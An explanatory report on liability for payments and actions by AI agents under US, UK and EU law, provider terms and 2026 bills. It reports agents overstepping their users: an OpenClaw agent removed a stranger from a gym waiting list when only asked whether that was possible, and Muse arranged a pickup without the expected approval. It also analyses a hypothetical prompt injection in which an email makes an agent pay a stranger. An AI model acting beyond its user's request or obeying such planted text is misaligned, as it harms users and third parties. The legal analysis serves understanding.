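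### When the bank has to refund

A binding contract settles matters between the user and the shop. Whether the bank must put money back is a separate question, and in the United States the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 answers it for bank accounts and debit cards. A transfer is unauthorised if:

1. someone other than the customer initiated it,
2. that person had no actual authority to do so, and
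3. the customer received no benefit from it.

The act excludes transfers by anyone the customer gave a card, code "or other means of access", until the customer tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. The official interpretation of Regulation E, the act's main regulation, applies this exclusion to relatives and co-workers who exceed the authority they were given. If a father gives his daughter his debit card for $40 of groceries and she spends $900, he bears the whole $900.

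An AI agent fits this test badly, but both obvious readings leave the user with the loss. If the agent is a tool, the user initiated the transfer. If the agent's provider counts as the person who initiated it, the user gave that provider the means of access. Disconnecting an agent in its own settings doesn't notify the bank, so it doesn't trigger the exception for notice. A user who has shared a bank password should notify the bank as well.

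One provision of Regulation E might shift the loss to agent providers. If a company issues a customer a means of access to an account at a bank and has no agreement with that bank, the company must follow the regulation's refund rules itself. Regulators wrote this provision with debit cards in mind. An agent provider that supplies its own payment credential might have issued a means of access, but one that only stores the customer's bank password probably hasn't.

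For credit cards, by contrast, federal law limits the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct makes others reasonably believe that someone has permission. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), Martin lent his card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300, and an Alabama court held that the $50 limit didn't apply because Martin had handed over the card voluntarily.

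A credit card gives the user a better position during a dispute. If they dispute a charge in writing within 60 days of the bill, they can withhold that amount while the card company investigates. They can also dispute charges for goods that never arrived or weren't what the shop agreed to supply. This doesn't cover goods that the agent ordered wrongly but the shop delivered as ordered. American Express offers protection against incorrect purchases by AI, and Kiplinger reported in November 2026 that no other credit card provider did.

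Under British and EU rules, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The bank has to prove this consent, and a record that somebody used the right password isn't necessarily enough. If the payment was unauthorised, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day, although it can make the customer bear up to £35 of the loss in Britain or €50 in the EU. A customer who was grossly negligent with their credentials can lose the whole amount. But if the bank failed to ask for the second proof of identity that the rules require, the customer generally bears none of the loss unless they acted fraudulently.

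### A $900 payment with three possible causes

Suppose $900 leaves a user's account in one of these ways:

- **Misreading:** the user asks for a hotel in March, and the agent books a non-refundable stay in May.
- **Hidden instruction:** text in a stranger's email causes the agent to pay the stranger.
- **Theft:** a thief copies the credentials from the agent's computer and makes the payment without the agent.

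In each case, assume that the agent had permission to pay and that the user didn't approve this particular payment.

| Cause | US bank account | US credit card | UK or EU bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading | The user pays | The user pays, unless the card offers extra protection | Probably the user pays |
| Hidden instruction | Unsettled | Unsettled, but the user can withhold the $900 during the dispute | Unsettled |
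| Theft | The bank refunds at least $850 if the user reports it promptly | The card company bears at least $850 | The bank refunds all but £35 or €50, unless the user was grossly negligent |

The booking mistake would be easier to undo if the agent had bought goods instead. British and EU consumers can cancel most online purchases of goods within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so they could return a dishwasher if the agent ordered the wrong one. That right doesn't cover hotel stays on fixed dates, and the United States has no general equivalent for online shopping.

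The hardest case is a payment caused by a hidden instruction. The user can argue that the attacker initiated the payment, had no authority and was never given access. Regulation E's official interpretation supports this argument, because it treats a transfer as unauthorised when someone obtained the customer's card or code by fraud. The bank can answer that the attacker obtained neither, and that the user's own tool made the payment with access the user had given it. Banks generally treat a payment as authorised when a scammer persuades an American customer to send it, and they could argue that fooling the customer's agent is no different.

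A court would have to decide whether the attacker used the agent to break in or tricked the customer or their agent into paying. A bank could refuse a refund by citing the Ninth Circuit's view that Perplexity's Assistant is a tool in the user's hands. But the Ninth Circuit was interpreting a hacking law, and a law meant to protect bank customers may require a different answer.

Since October 2024, banks in Britain have also had to reimburse most customers, up to £85,000, when a scammer tricks them into making a domestic bank transfer. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. Regulators designed the scheme for deceived people, so it isn't clear whether it covers a customer whose agent was deceived into making a payment the customer knew nothing about.

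Theft is the clearest case in the user's favour. The American exclusion for credentials that a user gives away covers only the person who received them from the user, not a thief. Carelessness doesn't raise an American customer's share above $50. The share can rise to $500 if the user knows the credentials are gone but doesn't report it within two business days, and the thief then takes more. A user who hasn't reported the theft within 60 days of the bank statement may bear later thefts in full. In Britain and the EU, a bank might argue that storing a password with an agent against the bank's rules is gross negligence. That argument is weaker for a token from the bank's own interface, which the bank designed for outside companies.

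If the user taps "approve" on a screen that clearly shows the payment, there is much less uncertainty about who bears the loss, and it is usually the user. The approval steps in Muse and dots prevent some losses, but they also make the remaining ones look like the result of the user's decision.

### How a mandate can protect everyone but the user

A signed mandate has the same effect. Banks in the United States, Britain and the EU have to show that a disputed payment was authorised, and a shop often has to answer the card company's questions about a disputed order. A signed mandate that states the hotel, price and dates is much better evidence of authorisation than a password.

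In the misread booking, the agent would probably have written May into the mandate, so the user can't argue that the payment went beyond what they signed. Their complaint is about the agent, but the mandate gives them no claim against the agent's provider.

A mandate gives the user proof when a payment breaks its limits, such as a $900 charge when it allowed only $200. It may also help when a hidden instruction caused the payment, if the money went to someone the mandate didn't cover. For the misread booking, the real-time records that Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would require could show that the user said March, but the bill wouldn't necessarily entitle the user to a refund. The bill applies to a "custodial user agent", which Fortune describes as one with transparent, documented, limited and revocable authority.

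### What the providers accept responsibility for

If neither the bank nor the shop gives a refund, the user's last resort is the agent provider, whose terms of service then matter a lot. *Meta's UK rollout for its Muse AI agent* (Bambridge, 2026) reports on a comparison in which Politico found that Meta is responsible for more of Muse's mistakes in Britain than in the United States, and that the British terms give consumers far more protection. British law explains part of the difference. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a company that sells a service to consumers must provide it with reasonable care and skill, and can't use its terms to escape that duty.

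American law gives companies more freedom to limit their liability. OpenAI's US consumer terms from December 2024 capped it at $100 or whatever the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was more. Meta's general terms have long had a similar limit. If the same limits apply to dots and Muse, someone who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 of the $900 from either company, and someone using Muse for free could recover up to $100. They would first have to show that the company was legally at fault.

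The products also differ in what they cover voluntarily. The Paypers' *Meta launches personal AI agent with Stripe powered checkout* reports that Muse's purchases come with Stripe's Link protections, which cover damaged or lost items and include free returns and a return guarantee on eligible purchases. These could help a user who received the wrong dishwasher, but are unlikely to help one whose hotel was booked for the wrong dates. Link also creates a one-time card for each transaction, so a thief who copied the number couldn't use it again. OpenAI avoids some disputes over dots by making users transfer money themselves.

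Other services put nearly all the loss on the user. Meta also owns Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Days after buying it, Meta changed the site's terms to make people "solely responsible" for what their agents do or fail to do, according to AiNews' *Meta updates Moltbook terms to make users liable for AI agent actions*. The terms of MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, go further. According to ConductAtlas' *MetaMask Terms of Use*, a user who gives an agent credentials remains fully responsible for its transactions, and the wallet's maker accepts no responsibility if somebody compromises the agent or it behaves in an unintended way. Under those terms, the user would bear the $900 loss in all three cases and would have no bank to ask for a refund.

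### Harm to people outside the deal

Terms of service bind only those who accept them. The person whom Andrew's OpenClaw agent removed from a gym waiting list had no agreement with Andrew, OpenClaw or Anthropic.

If a human employee of Andrew's had done this at work, Andrew might have been liable even if he had been careful himself. Courts developed that rule for employees, and it doesn't extend easily to tools, so the displaced gym member would probably have to show that someone was careless. Andrew had only asked whether moving up the list was possible. Anthropic trained the model, other developers wrote OpenClaw, and the booking company sold software with a flaw in it. Each could blame the others, and a lost place on a waiting list is worth far less than a lawyer would charge. The gym is better placed to act, since it can enforce its membership rules against Andrew.

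The buyer in the Muse keyboard sale is in a similar position. He waited about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). The seller, Matt Robb, said a standing message setting had let Muse arrange the visit, but he had expected another approval request first. It is hard to say whether Robb was careless in leaving the setting on or Meta was careless in designing it.

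The research institute LawAI told Congress that existing liability law will handle some harms from AI well but in other cases may penalise the wrong people and leave victims without compensation.

### Who should pay

Suppose a user has a 2% chance each year of losing $900 because of a misreading, an expected loss of $18. A better approval screen would cost the provider $5 per user and halve the risk, so it is worth building because it saves $9. But if users bear the losses, the provider gets none of that $9 unless customers notice the improvement and choose its agent because of it.

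| Who pays | What they have a reason to do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Read approval requests, set low limits and keep little money within the agent's reach | Users can't test or repair the model |
| The agent provider | Test the model, design clear approval screens and store credentials safely | Users may approve carelessly, and the provider may refuse useful tasks or charge more |
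| The bank | Spot unusual payments and require strong proof of identity | The bank can't see the user's instruction and may simply block agents |
| An insurer, under a compulsory policy | Charge more for riskier agents and pay victims even if a provider goes bankrupt | Insurers have few claims to set prices by, and flat premiums would reward careless providers |

*The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presents the options as deterrence through blame, governance through markets and quick relief for victims, and argues that the difficult part is combining them. It cites a journalist whose agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs. Nobody would sue over $31, so a rule that relies on lawsuits would do little to prevent that kind of mistake.

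Payment law in Britain and the EU already has a workable way to refund customers quickly and make the company that could have prevented the loss bear it. When a customer uses a licensed payment initiation service, the bank refunds an unauthorised payment first, then recovers the money from the service if the service was responsible. These services must carry insurance, which makes the bank more likely to get its money back. The same approach would suit agent losses caused by hidden instructions and stolen credentials well, because providers can do far more about both than users can. Cases where an agent misreads a request are less clear-cut. A provider should probably pay if its agent changed March to May without asking, but not if the user approved a screen that plainly said May.

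The arrangement would be hardest to apply to OpenClaw. Someone who installs it at home chooses the model, the accounts and the security settings, and the bank may have no provider from which to recover the loss. Requiring users to carry insurance, as drivers must, would cover such losses, but the requirement would be very difficult to enforce for a free program that anyone can download.

### Current proposals

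The SAFE AI Act contains the most ambitious liability proposal in Congress. Its discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, though most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The draft followed an outline that the bill's sponsors, led by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published in November 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Jacobs, 2026) describes the outline as a minimum that states could exceed.

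If a similar law had applied in Melbourne, the gym member who lost a place might have had a claim against Anthropic. Andrew probably couldn't have claimed for his own loss, because the user isn't a third party in the ordinary sense. The draft therefore provides the missing remedy for strangers but does little about the $900, unless a bank that refunded the user could itself claim as a third party.

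Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which has a similar focus, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would let people sue both developers and deployers for harm. It would also restrict unconscionable limits on liability, which might affect caps like the $100 one. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, the bill defines "developer" broadly enough to include a person who substantially modifies a product for their own personal use, so a hobbyist who rewrites parts of OpenClaw might count as one.

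The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, has drafted model bills for legislators to adapt. Its *Product liability model bill one pager* (2026) treats the developer as the manufacturer of its AI model unless someone else alters the model substantially and unforeseeably. Courts would judge whether the model was defective partly by its human controls, security and testing. That could help users whose agents followed hidden instructions, if the law covered purely financial losses. Under the institute's *Strict liability model bill one pager* (2026), developers would be liable without proof of fault, but only for catastrophic harm, so the bill wouldn't cover a mistaken hotel booking.

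None of the congressional proposals is law. Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

The European Union withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over AI. Recent incidents with agents have renewed calls for such a law. Jahangir (2026) discusses these calls with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and the destruction of personal data, so it might help someone whose agent deleted their private photos, but it doesn't cover a purely financial loss like the $900.

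British regulators are relying on existing law, including the consumer rules that the CMA applies to agents. When Meta's Muse launched in Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority told technology companies to assess whether their agents provide regulated services such as payments or financial advice. According to The News International's *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026), the authority warned that calling a business a technology provider doesn't exempt it from regulation. If an agent counts as a payment initiation service, a bank that has refunded a customer could recover the money from the agent's provider.
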